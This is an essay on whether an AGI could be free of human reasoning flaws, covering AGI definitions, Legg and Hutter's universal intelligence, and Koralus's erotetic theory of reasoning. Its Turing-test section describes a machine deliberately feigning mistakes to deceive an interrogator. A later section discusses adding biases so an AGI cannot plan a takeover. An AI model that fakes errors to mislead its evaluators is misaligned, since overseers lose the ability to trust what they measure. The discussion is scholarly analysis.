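# Would an AGI without reasoning flaws still be AGI? Whether the flawed and useful parts of general intelligence can be separated

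## The claim and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with cognitive abilities about as broad and strong as a human's, though definitions differ in ways that matter here. Humans also make systematic reasoning errors. For example, irrelevant numbers sway their estimates, and they accept weak arguments for conclusions they like. Some writers hold that such flaws cannot be separated from generality, the ability to handle many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. If they are right, removing the flaws would also remove the generality, and the resulting system would not be AGI.

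The immediate source of the claim is a Forbes column, known here through a short summary, News Minimalist's *AGI likely inherits human imperfections, lacking perfection*. The claim conflates two ideas. The first, that AGI will inherit human imperfections, is a prediction about how people will build it. A system that learns from human writing may well pick up human habits of error, but it might be able to lose them and keep its abilities, as a person can lose an accent and keep the language. The second idea, that removing the imperfections might strip away something essential, is the only one that bears on whether a flawless AGI is possible.

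### Errors, flaws, biases and limits

An *error* is a single wrong answer or conclusion. Someone who puts the length of the Danube at 2,000 kilometres has made one, since the river is about 2,850 kilometres long. A *reasoning flaw* is a disposition to produce errors of a certain kind, judged by a stated norm such as logic or probability theory. Take a person who habitually reasons that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and so it must have rained. That person has a reasoning flaw even on days when it did rain. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgment from a norm, as when guesses about the Danube drift upward after the guessers see a large number that has nothing to do with rivers. (An *inductive bias*, in machine learning, is something else: the assumptions a learner needs in order to go beyond its data. It is not in itself a flaw.)

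Someone who never learned the length of the Danube has a *limit*. If they answer "I don't know", that is an *abstention*, which involves no error and shows no flaw.

Errors can also occur without any flaw in the reasoning. A researcher writing in Stuff describes a model with data on millions of dogs, but only their age, weight and height. It will probably separate Chihuahuas from Great Danes perfectly, but it may confuse an Alaskan malamute with another large breed because the breeds overlap on these measurements. Better reasoning would not help, since the data doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart. The model could abstain or give odds, but if it has to name a breed, it will sometimes be wrong.

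So "flawless" might mean never wrong, or it might mean never reasoning badly, and the first is a far heavier demand. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain before a dry day may have reasoned perfectly. (Never being ignorant would be heavier still, and nobody asks AGI for omniscience.)

Whether a disposition is a flaw also depends on the norm used to judge it. Suppose a walker jumps back at every rustle in the grass, and one rustle in a hundred is a snake. Count each jump as 1 unit of harm and each bite as 1,000. Standing still then results in 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units of harm per rustle on average, while jumping results in 1. A walker who concludes "snake" every time is wrong 99 times in 100 but still has the better policy. The disposition is therefore a flaw by the norm of accuracy but a good one by the norm of avoiding harm. A walker who could jump while believing "probably the wind"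 would satisfy both norms, so the false belief is useful only to a walker who would not jump without it.

*Are Cognitive Biases Design Flaws?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is largely a dispute over norms of this kind. A newcomer objects to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about a "design flaw" in human cognition, arguing that biases helped people survive and reproduce, so at worst they are obsolete. Another participant replies that evolution shaped brains to spread genes, a goal this participant hardly shares, and that what matters is truth. Both can be right about the same bias because they judge it against different goals. However, the newcomer's argument gives little support to the claim about AGI, because a bias that helped people reproduce need not have made their intelligence more general.

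### Three versions of the claim

According to the *definitional version*, a system must have human-like flaws to count as AGI because that is part of what the term means. Evidence for this has to come from how people use the term. A widely accepted definition that required human-like error would support it. So would a general reluctance to apply the term to a system that does everything a person can do but is never swayed by an irrelevant number. Definitions based only on abilities count against it, and *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) disputes even the common assumption that AGI and human-level AI have equivalent capabilities. People do use the term loosely, though. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said in September 2026 that AGI was here, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition.

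The *impossibility version* is that no system can be both fully general and free of error. This covers every system that anyone could ever build, so examples of actual systems that make mistakes cannot establish it, however many there are. A proof would have to start from acceptable assumptions and show that any system that handles every task in some broad class must get some of them wrong. A single counterexample would refute the claim. Critics can also attack a proof by finding an assumption that AGI need not satisfy, such as that the system must answer every question. A system that abstains from everything never errs, but it has no abilities either, so the claim depends heavily on how much abstaining we decide "fully general" allows.

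The *shared-mechanism version* is the claim that the same processes produce both the errors and the abilities in minds like ours. The evidence for or against it is experimental. If the people most prone to some error were also the best at some valuable skill, that would be suggestive, though a third factor might explain both. It would be stronger evidence if interfering with one process reduced both the error and the skill. A *dissociation*, in which a person lacks the flaw but has the ability intact, is evidence against the claim because it suggests that the ability doesn't require the flaw.

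These claims are different enough that support for one does not carry over to the others. In the human throat, food and air share a passage, and people sometimes choke. If a surgeon removes the larynx and gives the patient a separate opening for air, food can no longer go down the wrong way, but the patient loses their natural voice. The shared mechanism is therefore hard to undo in humans without losing something useful, but separation is not impossible, since dolphins keep the two passages apart and still make many sounds. Similarly, if psychologists showed that human memory errors and human imagination come from one process, that would not settle whether another kind of mind could have the imagination without the errors.

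Inference in the other direction fails for a logical reason. Suppose someone proves that every general system makes some error:

$$\forall S\ \exists e:\ S \text{ makes } e.$$

To show that a particular human flaw is unavoidable, one would need a kind of error that every general system makes:

$$\exists e\ \forall S:\ S \text{ makes } e.$$

The second statement does not follow from the first, just as everybody having a mother does not mean that one person is everybody's mother. A theorem of the weaker kind allows for an AGI that has none of our familiar biases but makes other errors. It also allows for an AGI that reasons flawlessly and errs only when it lacks information, like the dog classifier.

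The definitional version, if true, would rule out a flawless AGI, but only in the way the meaning of "bachelor" rules out married bachelors. An engineer who built a system with every human ability and no human flaw would only have to call it something other than AGI.

### Human flaws as accidents

The opposing view is that human flaws are accidents of evolution and hardware, which a designed mind could lack. Yudkowsky, in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, calls the human mind "just a hack coughed up by natural selection". Participants in the LessWrong discussion argue that natural selection keeps whatever did better than the previous version, so it can get stuck on a design that any small change would make worse, even if a very different design would be much better. It also has to build with existing parts. One participant gives the example of the genetic code, in which all 64 three-letter codons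 already have a use, so adding a new amino acid would mean reworking a huge amount of existing machinery. The same participant suspects that an organism without cognitive biases would need a much more powerful brain than nature can build from such parts. Engineers who work in silicon have different constraints.

The most systematic list is in Sotala's 2012 survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Sotala counts faulty heuristics, human-centric biases and socially motivated cognition among the human handicaps that a digital mind might escape. Some of these look more accidental than others, and socially motivated cognition is probably the best case for the accident view. *AI Advantages*, a wiki entry that draws on Sotala, mentions the proposal that people evolved to acquire socially beneficial beliefs, true or not. Solving unfamiliar problems does not seem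 to require that. Nor does it seem to require human-centric bias, the tendency to imagine God or an AI as if it had a human mind, which persists even when people are explicitly told to avoid it.

Faulty heuristics are harder to dismiss because, according to the wiki entry, some of them may do the best possible job with human computational resources, and a machine's resources are finite too. According to the introduction to *The Machine in the Ghost*, a book of Yudkowsky's essays, though, people could apparently get a lot more out of their evidence than they do, even with limited resources. If that is right, limited resources account for only some human errors, but it does not show which ones.

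A more abstract argument appeals to the size of the space of possible minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that biological minds "occupy a small corner" of it. This is a good reason not to infer the limits of general intelligence from humans, but a weaker reason to think that the space contains a mind that is both general and flawless. Even an infinite set can lack a member with a given combination of properties, as the whole numbers include no even prime greater than two.

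Yudkowsky (2007), in *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, likewise argues that minds-in-general have potential advantages over evolved ones. But the same chapter analyses general intelligence as a complex supersystem of interdependent specialised processes, and this interdependence would make a flaw difficult to remove. *AI Advantages* similarly qualifies its claim that digital minds could share self-contained skill modules with the phrase "to the extent that skills can be modularized". The dispute is over whether abilities can be separated from one another and from the errors that accompany them.

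A commentary at IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, treats Sotala's survey as evidence that future AIs could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans. To support that conclusion, a machine need only lack some human handicaps. Answering the claim about AGI requires a machine that lacks them and keeps its full breadth. Even if a flaw arose by accident, other abilities may have come to depend on it, as the human voice depends on the layout of the throat, which is also an accident of evolution.

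### Testing whether a flaw is separable

A flaw is *separable* if someone can remove it without losing the abilities it accompanies. The direct test is to measure breadth of ability, remove the flaw, and measure again.

Let $f$ be the rate at which a system shows the flaw on problems that invite it, and let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be its scores on a wide range of tasks, some of them unfamiliar. After the intervention the experimenter measures the same quantities again, as $f'$ and $a'_1, \dots, a'_n$. The flaw is separable in that system if

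$$f' \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a'_i \geq a_i - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for noise in the measurements. "For every $i$" matters, because an average can hide the loss. A system that can no longer draw analogies but has improved slightly at everything else may have the same mean score as before, and it has become less general.

The problems used to measure $f'$ should be new, because the system may have learned the answers to old ones. Abstentions need a separate count, because a correction that makes a system decline more questions can remove some ability along with the errors. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. After a correction, it declines 400 of them, gets 590 right and 10 wrong. Its error rate on the questions it answers has fallen from 20% to under 2%, but it now gives 210 fewer correct answers.

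If a flaw can be removed from one general system while the system stays general, the flaw is separable in that system, and the claim that no general system can do without it is false. A failed attempt shows only that the intervention was too blunt, and a more precise one might still work. Even when two flaws can each be removed alone, it may not be possible to remove both, because the system may fall back on one when it loses the other.

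Researchers cannot switch off a single disposition in a person and leave the rest of the mind unchanged. They have to compare people who happen to lack a flaw with people who have it, and the two groups will differ in other ways too. Software allows a cleaner comparison because an experimenter can copy a system, alter one copy and keep the other as a control.

An experiment on whether changing a model affects its generality has to keep the testing conditions fixed. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer its goals, with the standard testing software. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. An experimenter who changed the testing software along with the model could mistake the software's effect for a change in the model's generality.

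## Whether definitions of AGI leave room for a system without flaws

The definitional version of the claim is that a system without human-like flaws could not be AGI because of what the term means. A test case is a hypothetical system that does every cognitive task at least as well as a typical adult and has no reasoning flaws, though it can still be wrong when it lacks information, as the dog classifier is. If the usual definitions count this system as AGI, the definitional version is false, even if nobody can build it.

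### Definitions that set a minimum

Most definitions of AGI set a minimum for what a system must be able to do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine definitions. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asks for resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" human intelligence. A system that exceeds any of these standards still meets it.

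Morris and colleagues propose their own scale, on which a "Competent AGI" performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert AGI" at or above the 90th, and an "Exceptional AGI" at or above the 99th. The top level is artificial superintelligence, a general system that outperforms every human. The imaginary system without reasoning flaws would be at least roughly Competent. It might not be superhuman, since someone who never commits a fallacy can still have an average memory for stories. It would count as superintelligence only if it outperformed every human, whether or not its reasoning had flaws.

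Definitions of this kind have a common form. Let $a_i(S)$ be the score of system $S$ on task $i$, and let $t_i$ be the minimum for that task. Then

$$S \text{ is AGI} \iff a_i(S) \geq t_i \ \text{ for nearly every } i.$$

The rule says "nearly every" because Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual humans are uneven too. Under such a rule, a higher score can never turn a pass into a failure. A definition would exclude the imaginary system only if it also set a maximum, such as requiring a system to get at least one logic puzzle in ten wrong. Among the nine, only the Turing test has anything like a maximum, because performing too well can reveal that a system is a machine.

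Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, express the minimum as a score. They define AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and weight each at 10%. A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, getting full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

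On this scale, errors can only lower a score. Four of the hundred points are for not making things up when retrieving knowledge, and both models got zero. One sample question is what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and the right response is that he never campaigned there. A system that did everything else perfectly but kept making things up in this way would score 96%, which is not AGI. So this definition comes closer to forbidding a flaw than to requiring one. But it doesn't require flawlessness, since Hendrycks and colleagues equate 100% with a "highly proficient" educated person, and such people make mistakes.

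Forgetting is the nearest thing to a flaw on any of these lists of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties and compares a system with a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. It defines reasoning as the ability to draw *valid* conclusions, so a fallacy counts as a failure to reason. But it lists forgetting as an ability under memory and describes it as removing outdated, wrong or irrelevant information. A system without flaws could have this skill, since it means forgetting an old door code, for example, and not the new one.

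These definitions are better at detecting abilities than flaws, because a flaw is a tendency. A system that commits a fallacy unless the tester adds "reason carefully" has the ability to avoid the fallacy but still has the flaw. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, makes a related criticism of the psychometric approach for leaving open whether performance in response to prompts is enough. Burnell and colleagues likewise treat what a system *tends* to do as a separate subject from what it can do. A system could therefore qualify as AGI with many flaws or with none.

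### Reward across all environments

The most abstract of the standard definitions does not mention humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent acts, the environment responds with an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Its intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

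Here $\pi$ is the agent, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each environment has a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simpler environments count for more. A 10-bit description gives a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit description gives about a millionth.

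One of their examples shows how this measure treats errors. An agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads in a toss of two fair coins. The best policy is to guess "one" every time, which earns 50 cents a round on average. An agent that does this is wrong half the time but has no reasoning flaw. Another agent believes heads are "due" after two tails and switches its guess to "two". In those rounds it is right a quarter of the time and earns 25 cents on average. The measure penalises this flaw, but no policy could avoid the first agent's errors.

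A flaw can help in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent person will say yes without hesitating, and the stranger then shoots them, as planned from the start. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions *most likely* to succeed, even if they sometimes fail. Since every environment in $E$ has a positive weight, a flaw that lowers expected reward in some environments and raises it in none must lower $\Upsilon$, provided that nothing else about the agent changes. (Under the shared-mechanism version of the claim, that condition doesn't hold for minds like ours.) AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks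 the action with the greatest expected reward, has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it exactly.

$\Upsilon$ is a scale with no threshold for AGI, so it does not determine which systems qualify. But any threshold someone added would be a minimum score, and removing a flaw without other losses could not push a system below it.

Pei Wang, an AI researcher, offers the definition most favourable to the view that intelligence involves imperfection. He defines intelligence as adapting to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources", so a being that knew everything and could compute anything instantly would not qualify. Legg and Hutter reply that the condition is either superfluous or wrong. If our universe limits every agent's resources, every agent meets the condition. If it doesn't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they think it would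 be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

Even if Wang is right, the definition requires a system to have limits, which are different from flaws. The imaginary system has incomplete knowledge and a finite computer, and it adapts to its surroundings as well as those limits allow. A definition can't settle whether scarce computation forces a reasoner into systematic bias.

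### Definitions by human-like process

Morris and colleagues recommend defining AGI by "capabilities, not processes", so a system need not think like a human to qualify. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, however, argues in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, that we attribute intelligence to others when we think they produce their behaviour in ways "appropriately similar" to ours. His counterexample to purely behavioural definitions is an enormous look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation but that nobody would call intelligent.

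The table doesn't support the definitional version, even though it could be flawless and still not qualify. Replacing some of its entries with typical human mistakes would make it no more intelligent, so it fails to qualify for some reason other than its lack of flaws.

Whether a flawless system qualifies depends on how much similarity to us is appropriate. If the system had to share our reasoning so closely that it also fell for our fallacies, a flawless system would be excluded by definition. Maudlin does not seem to want anything so strict, and says the inference to intelligence would be much more plausible for a silicon-based alien that had evolved. If the system only had to be similar in a broader way, such as learning from experience and building models of the world, a flawless system could qualify unless those processes always produce flaws. The claim that they always do is the shared-mechanism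 version again, and it needs experimental evidence.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik raises a more radical objection, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, partly because cognitive abilities can be in tension. Young children learn fast and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If that tension holds for every possible mind, no system can be the best at everything, but the definitions above don't require that. Their minimums are at or near human level, and ordinary adults both learn and plan well enough to meet most of them. Gopnik's example is also a trade-off between two abilities, and weak planning can be a limit without being a flaw.

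### Tolerating imperfection and requiring it

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature by four researchers at the University of California San Diego, argues that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, human-like architecture or superhuman ability. Chen calls it a "common misconception that AGI must be perfect", since no individual human is. They also respond to the objection that language models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as facts. In a passage quoted by a critic in the comments at Daily Nous, they say humans are also prone to "false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions", often asserting them confidently.

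In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus expands on a reply in Nature that he wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term "AGI", which they say always meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, including reliability and resistance to systematic failure. They argue that good benchmark scores do not establish these qualities, and that similar outputs can come from different processes. In one study they cite, people and language models often reached the same verdicts on the reliability of news sources. But when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

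The two sides disagree about how many flaws a system may have and still be AGI. Chen and colleagues would allow about as many as a human has. Marcus, also a co-author of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, would allow fewer, at least of the systematic kind. Neither side suggests that a system could have too few flaws to be AGI. Elisa Freschi, the critic at Daily Nous, comes closest to suggesting this when she objects that language models make completely different mistakes from humans, but her objection would not apply to a system that made no mistakes.

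It is easy to slide from "AGI need not be perfect" to "AGI must be imperfect". Write $G(S)$ for "$S$ is generally intelligent" and $F(S)$ for "$S$ has reasoning flaws". Chen and colleagues hold that some systems have both:

$$\exists S:\ G(S) \wedge F(S).$$

The definitional version needs something much stronger:

$$\forall S:\ G(S) \Rightarrow F(S).$$

A definition that says an AGI doesn't have to be perfect allows flaws without requiring them. Similarly, a driving test may allow fifteen minor faults, but a candidate who makes none can still pass.

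The fact that all humans have flaws tells us little about whether the term "general intelligence" implies flaws. All humans also have livers, which the term does not imply. Chen and colleagues distinguish the requirements of intelligence from traits that evolution happened to give humans. They count the human body among the inessential traits and give no reason to treat cognitive biases differently. Flaws probably seem essential because every general intelligence we know well is human. The pattern in humans may still be evidence that flaws and abilities have a common cause.

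### The claims of September 2026

The argument over definitions became more pressing when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which prompted Huang and Brockman to say that AGI was here. The AGI Society responded on 10 September 2026 that there was no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers had proposed. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests systems in unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Astra's results on other benchmarks were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench.

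AGI has no agreed test, so nobody can say that the term officially leaves room for a flawless system, but the disputants' standards suggest that it does. Marcus, responding to Huang, referred to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. Marcus and Brundage count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. A system could therefore fail two tasks and still meet their threshold, and a system that passed all ten would exceed it.

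### The Turing test and deliberate mistakes

The first test on the AGI Society's list instead measures how closely a machine resembles a human. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine can therefore fail by performing better than a human as well as by performing worse.

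If the interrogator in a Turing test asks for 4,817 × 962, a machine that instantly gives the correct answer, 4,633,954, reveals that it is a machine. Turing anticipated this objection. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his reply that the machine "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". For example, it might wait forty seconds and answer 4,633,854, as if it had forgotten to carry a one.

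The machine's answer is wrong, but that doesn't necessarily mean its reasoning is flawed. It worked out the product, estimated how long a person would take and what slip a person might make, and chose its reply accordingly. If every step was right, its reasoning is no more flawed than that of a teacher who writes a wrong sum on the board for pupils to correct. If someone then told the machine that the game was over and a bridge design depended on the product, a feigned mistake would disappear but a real flaw would remain.

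To pass the Turing test, a machine needs either human reasoning flaws or the ability and willingness to imitate them. The interrogator sees only text and cannot tell which it has, and this weakens the test as support for the claim that an AGI must have flaws by definition. A flawless system that can do everything people can do would be able to imitate flaws, since actors and novelists often imitate bad reasoning. The test would exclude such a system only if it were unwilling to pretend. We would normally call that honesty, and it would be strange to count it against a machine's intelligence.

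Human-like mistakes have also helped weak programs. Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English so that judges would forgive its typing errors and gaps in its knowledge. It convinced 33% of them. Legg and Hutter mention the opposite mistake, in which a judge took a human for a machine because no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. They report the common criticism that the Turing test measures humanness rather than intelligence, and say that faking typing errors "clearly goes against the purpose of the test". Morris and colleagues set the test aside as a criterion for AGI because language models already pass some versions of it. By Johnson's account, judges in a 2025 study took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans.

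### Flaws that designers add

Trazzi and Yampolskiy use the term *artificial stupidity* for limits that designers deliberately add so that a machine matches human ability at a task. Game designers already do this when they make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot, so that the player notices the attack and has a chance. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to make AGI safer in the same way, by restricting its memory and processing speed. They regard more than about 10 gigabytes of storage as unsafe because the system could then keep a copy of Wikipedia. They also list human biases to build in. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take, would supposedly stop an AGI from successfully planning a takeover. Status quo bias would make it favour inaction.

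Unlike the machine in Turing's game, such a system would have real flaws, since it would believe its bad forecasts. But the proposal counts against the claim that AGI has flaws by definition. Trazzi and Yampolskiy state that an AGI is not *a priori* subject to human computational and cognitive limits, so they think someone has to add them. That would be unnecessary if a system had to have flaws to count as AGI.

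They also concede that it may be impossible to build a system that works under such heavy constraints and "still exhibits general intelligence". They worry that human limits might *remove* generality. A bias could do so, since an AGI that cannot plan a takeover because it misjudges how long things take will have the same trouble planning a hospital.

### Whether imperfection is constitutive of intelligence

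A few writers argue that imperfection is part of intelligence itself. In *Imperfection as a Constitutive Property of Artificial Intelligence*, Sanctus (2025) treats imperfection as both "a constitutive element of intelligence" and a design principle, because errors, unpredictability and emotional nuance mark human intelligence. Sanctus adds that excessive optimisation in predictive policing and healthcare can entrench bias and undermine human judgment, so designers should balance precision with human-like unpredictability.

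Imperfection can hardly be both essential to intelligence and something designers should be advised to build in. If it were essential, no intelligent system could exist without it, just as no triangle can exist without three sides, and the advice would be unnecessary. The advice makes sense only if designers could leave imperfection out and still have an intelligent system, though perhaps a less trustworthy one. The argument therefore supports at most a claim about what kind of AI we should want, although the title makes a claim about what intelligence is.

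The policing example does not support even that claim very well. Suppose a program sends patrols wherever past arrests were most frequent. The patrols make more arrests there, the new records seem to confirm the prediction, and the program sends still more patrols. The program treats arrests as a measure of crime, which is a reasoning flaw by any sensible norm. Some unpredictability would help, because patrols sent to randomly chosen districts would gather the missing data. But randomising in order to learn more is good reasoning, so the example supports using randomness to remove a flaw.

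A more defensible claim is that anything we would call intelligent must be able to be wrong. Predicting tomorrow's weather or guessing what a stranger wants requires going beyond the available data, which risks error. Occasional error is therefore a plausible part of general intelligence, at least for a being that isn't omniscient. This doesn't make flaws part of it, since one can take that risk and still reason well, as the rain forecaster does.

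We can also test the constitutive claim against ordinary usage by imagining someone who loses their flaws one at a time. Trazzi and Yampolskiy mention the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge it more probable that a woman called Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. No one would say that a student who stops making this mistake after a statistics course has become less intelligent. Suppose the student stops seeing streaks in coin tosses the next year, and stops favouring evidence for their existing opinions the year after, without losing any ability. It is hard to say when we would stop calling the student generally intelligent. Anyone who objects that a real person would lose some ability in the process is making a claim about how minds work, rather than about what "general intelligence" means.

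## One reasoning procedure for sound and fallacious conclusions

The philosopher Philipp Koralus has proposed a common cause for people's competence and their fallacies. According to the *erotetic theory of reasoning* (from the Greek word for asking questions), people treat one piece of information as a question and the next as its answer, and this habit produces their valid conclusions and many of their invalid ones. *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* (Koralus and Mascarenhas, 2013) worked out the theory for simple deductive arguments, and Koralus's book *Reason and Inquiry* later extended it to probability and decisions. If the theory is right, it supports the shared-mechanism version of the claim about AGI, but it also describes a way to remove the fallacies and the drawbacks of doing so.

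### Dropping an alternative too early

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a card problem. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

About 60% of respondents say that it does. They are wrong, because if John had a queen, Mary a jack and Sally a king, both premises would be true but Mary would have no ace.

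According to the theory, the mistake starts when the reasoner takes the "or" premise, which lists alternatives, as a question about whether the ace-and-king or the queen-and-jack situation holds. Keeping several possibilities in mind is tiring, so the reasoner wants to settle the question. The reasoner then learns that Sally has a king. This matches part of the first alternative and nothing in the second, so the reasoner treats it as a complete answer and drops the second. Only the ace-and-king situation is left, so the reasoner concludes that Mary has an ace.

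The error is dropping John's queen. The second alternative did not mention kings, but the reasoner treated it as ruling them out.

In symbols, an alternative $\gamma$ is a set of facts, and a question $\Gamma$ is a set of alternatives. When the reasoner learns a new fact $\delta$, and at least one alternative contains it, the question shrinks to

$$\Gamma[\delta] = \{\gamma \in \Gamma : \delta \in \gamma\}.$$

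If no alternative contains $\delta$, the reasoner adds it to all of them. (This simplifies the 2013 rule, which also handles more complex answers and keeps a store of established facts.) In the card problem, $\Gamma = \{AK, QJ\}$ and the new fact is $K$, so the result is $\{AK\}$, and the reasoner concludes $A$.

The same rule often gives the right answer. According to Koralus and Mascarenhas, people represent a conditional such as "If it rained, the street is wet" as two alternatives: it rained and the street is wet, or it did not rain ($\{RW, \neg R\}$). $R$ appears only in the first alternative, so a reasoner who learns that it rained drops the second and concludes that the street is wet. This inference, *modus ponens*, is valid, and almost everyone gets it right.

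Now suppose the reasoner learns that the street is wet. $W$ also appears only in the first alternative, so the reasoner again drops the second and concludes that it rained. This is the fallacy from the first section, where a person infers rain from wet streets. The question and the rule are the same in both cases, but "it did not rain" conflicts with "it rained" and not with "the street is wet". The rule drops an alternative that doesn't match the new information, whether or not the two conflict.

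The theory also explains why some valid inferences are hard. People find *modus tollens*, such as inferring from "the street is not wet" that it did not rain, harder than modus ponens. The new fact $\neg W$ matches neither alternative, so the reasoner adds it to both and gets $\{RW\neg W, \neg R\neg W\}$. The reasoner then needs an extra step to notice that the first alternative contradicts itself.

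Koralus and Mascarenhas also used the theory to predict a new fallacy. Suppose John and Mary will come to the party, or Bill and Sue will. The fallacy is to infer that if John comes, Mary will come too. This does not follow, because John might come with Bill and Sue. All 20 participants in an online survey accepted the inference, including the 13 who had made no mistakes on the control problems. The sample is small, but the result is some evidence that people can reason well on similar problems and still commit the fallacy.

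### Removing the fallacy by asking more questions

The reasoner can avoid the mistake about Mary by asking, before using the news about Sally, whether there is a king in each situation. The first alternative already has one. The second could go either way, so it splits in two:

$$\{AK,\ QJ\} \;\longrightarrow\; \{AK,\ QJK,\ QJ\neg K\}.$$

The news of a king now matches both $AK$ and $QJK$. Mary has an ace in only one of them, so the reasoner can no longer conclude that she has an ace.

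The same precaution blocks the inference from wet streets to rain. Asking whether the street is wet turns $\{RW, \neg R\}$ into $\{RW, \neg RW, \neg R\neg W\}$. Learning that it is wet leaves $\{RW, \neg RW\}$, so it may or may not have rained. The valid inference from rain to a wet street survives, because asking whether it rained splits neither $RW$ nor $\neg R$.

This works in general. Once the reasoner has asked about a fact, every alternative contains either that fact or its negation. The alternatives that don't match the new information are then exactly the ones that contradict it, so the reasoner drops only alternatives that are logically ruled out.

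Koralus uses the term *erotetic equilibrium* for the state in which a reasoner could still reach a conclusion whatever further questions were raised. The conclusion about the wet street meets this standard, but the one about Mary's ace fails after one question. For the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", Koralus and Mascarenhas prove that a reasoner who asks about every basic statement in a premise before accepting it will draw only valid conclusions and, given unlimited time and memory, can reach every valid conclusion.

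*Review of Philipp Koralus' Reason and Inquiry* (Hoek, 2023) says the book contains roughly analogous theorems for quantifiers, probability and decisions, though Hoek found a slip in one printed theorem that an added condition repairs. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) gives the overall result that judgments in equilibrium meet the standards of classical logic, probabilistic coherence and rational choice theory. The usual standard for probability is Bayesian updating, which means shifting belief towards each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence. For decisions, the usual standard is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

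These theorems are about reasoning flaws rather than errors. Someone in perfect equilibrium can still reach a false conclusion from a false premise.

Reaching equilibrium can also require keeping track of many alternatives. Each yes-or-no question can split every alternative in two, so $n$ questions produce up to $2^n$ alternatives, or 1,024 for ten questions. Koralus and Mascarenhas accept an estimate that people can handle only five to seven at once. Even saying that three things are not all true leaves seven possibilities, and in a study they cite, no participant could consistently list them all.

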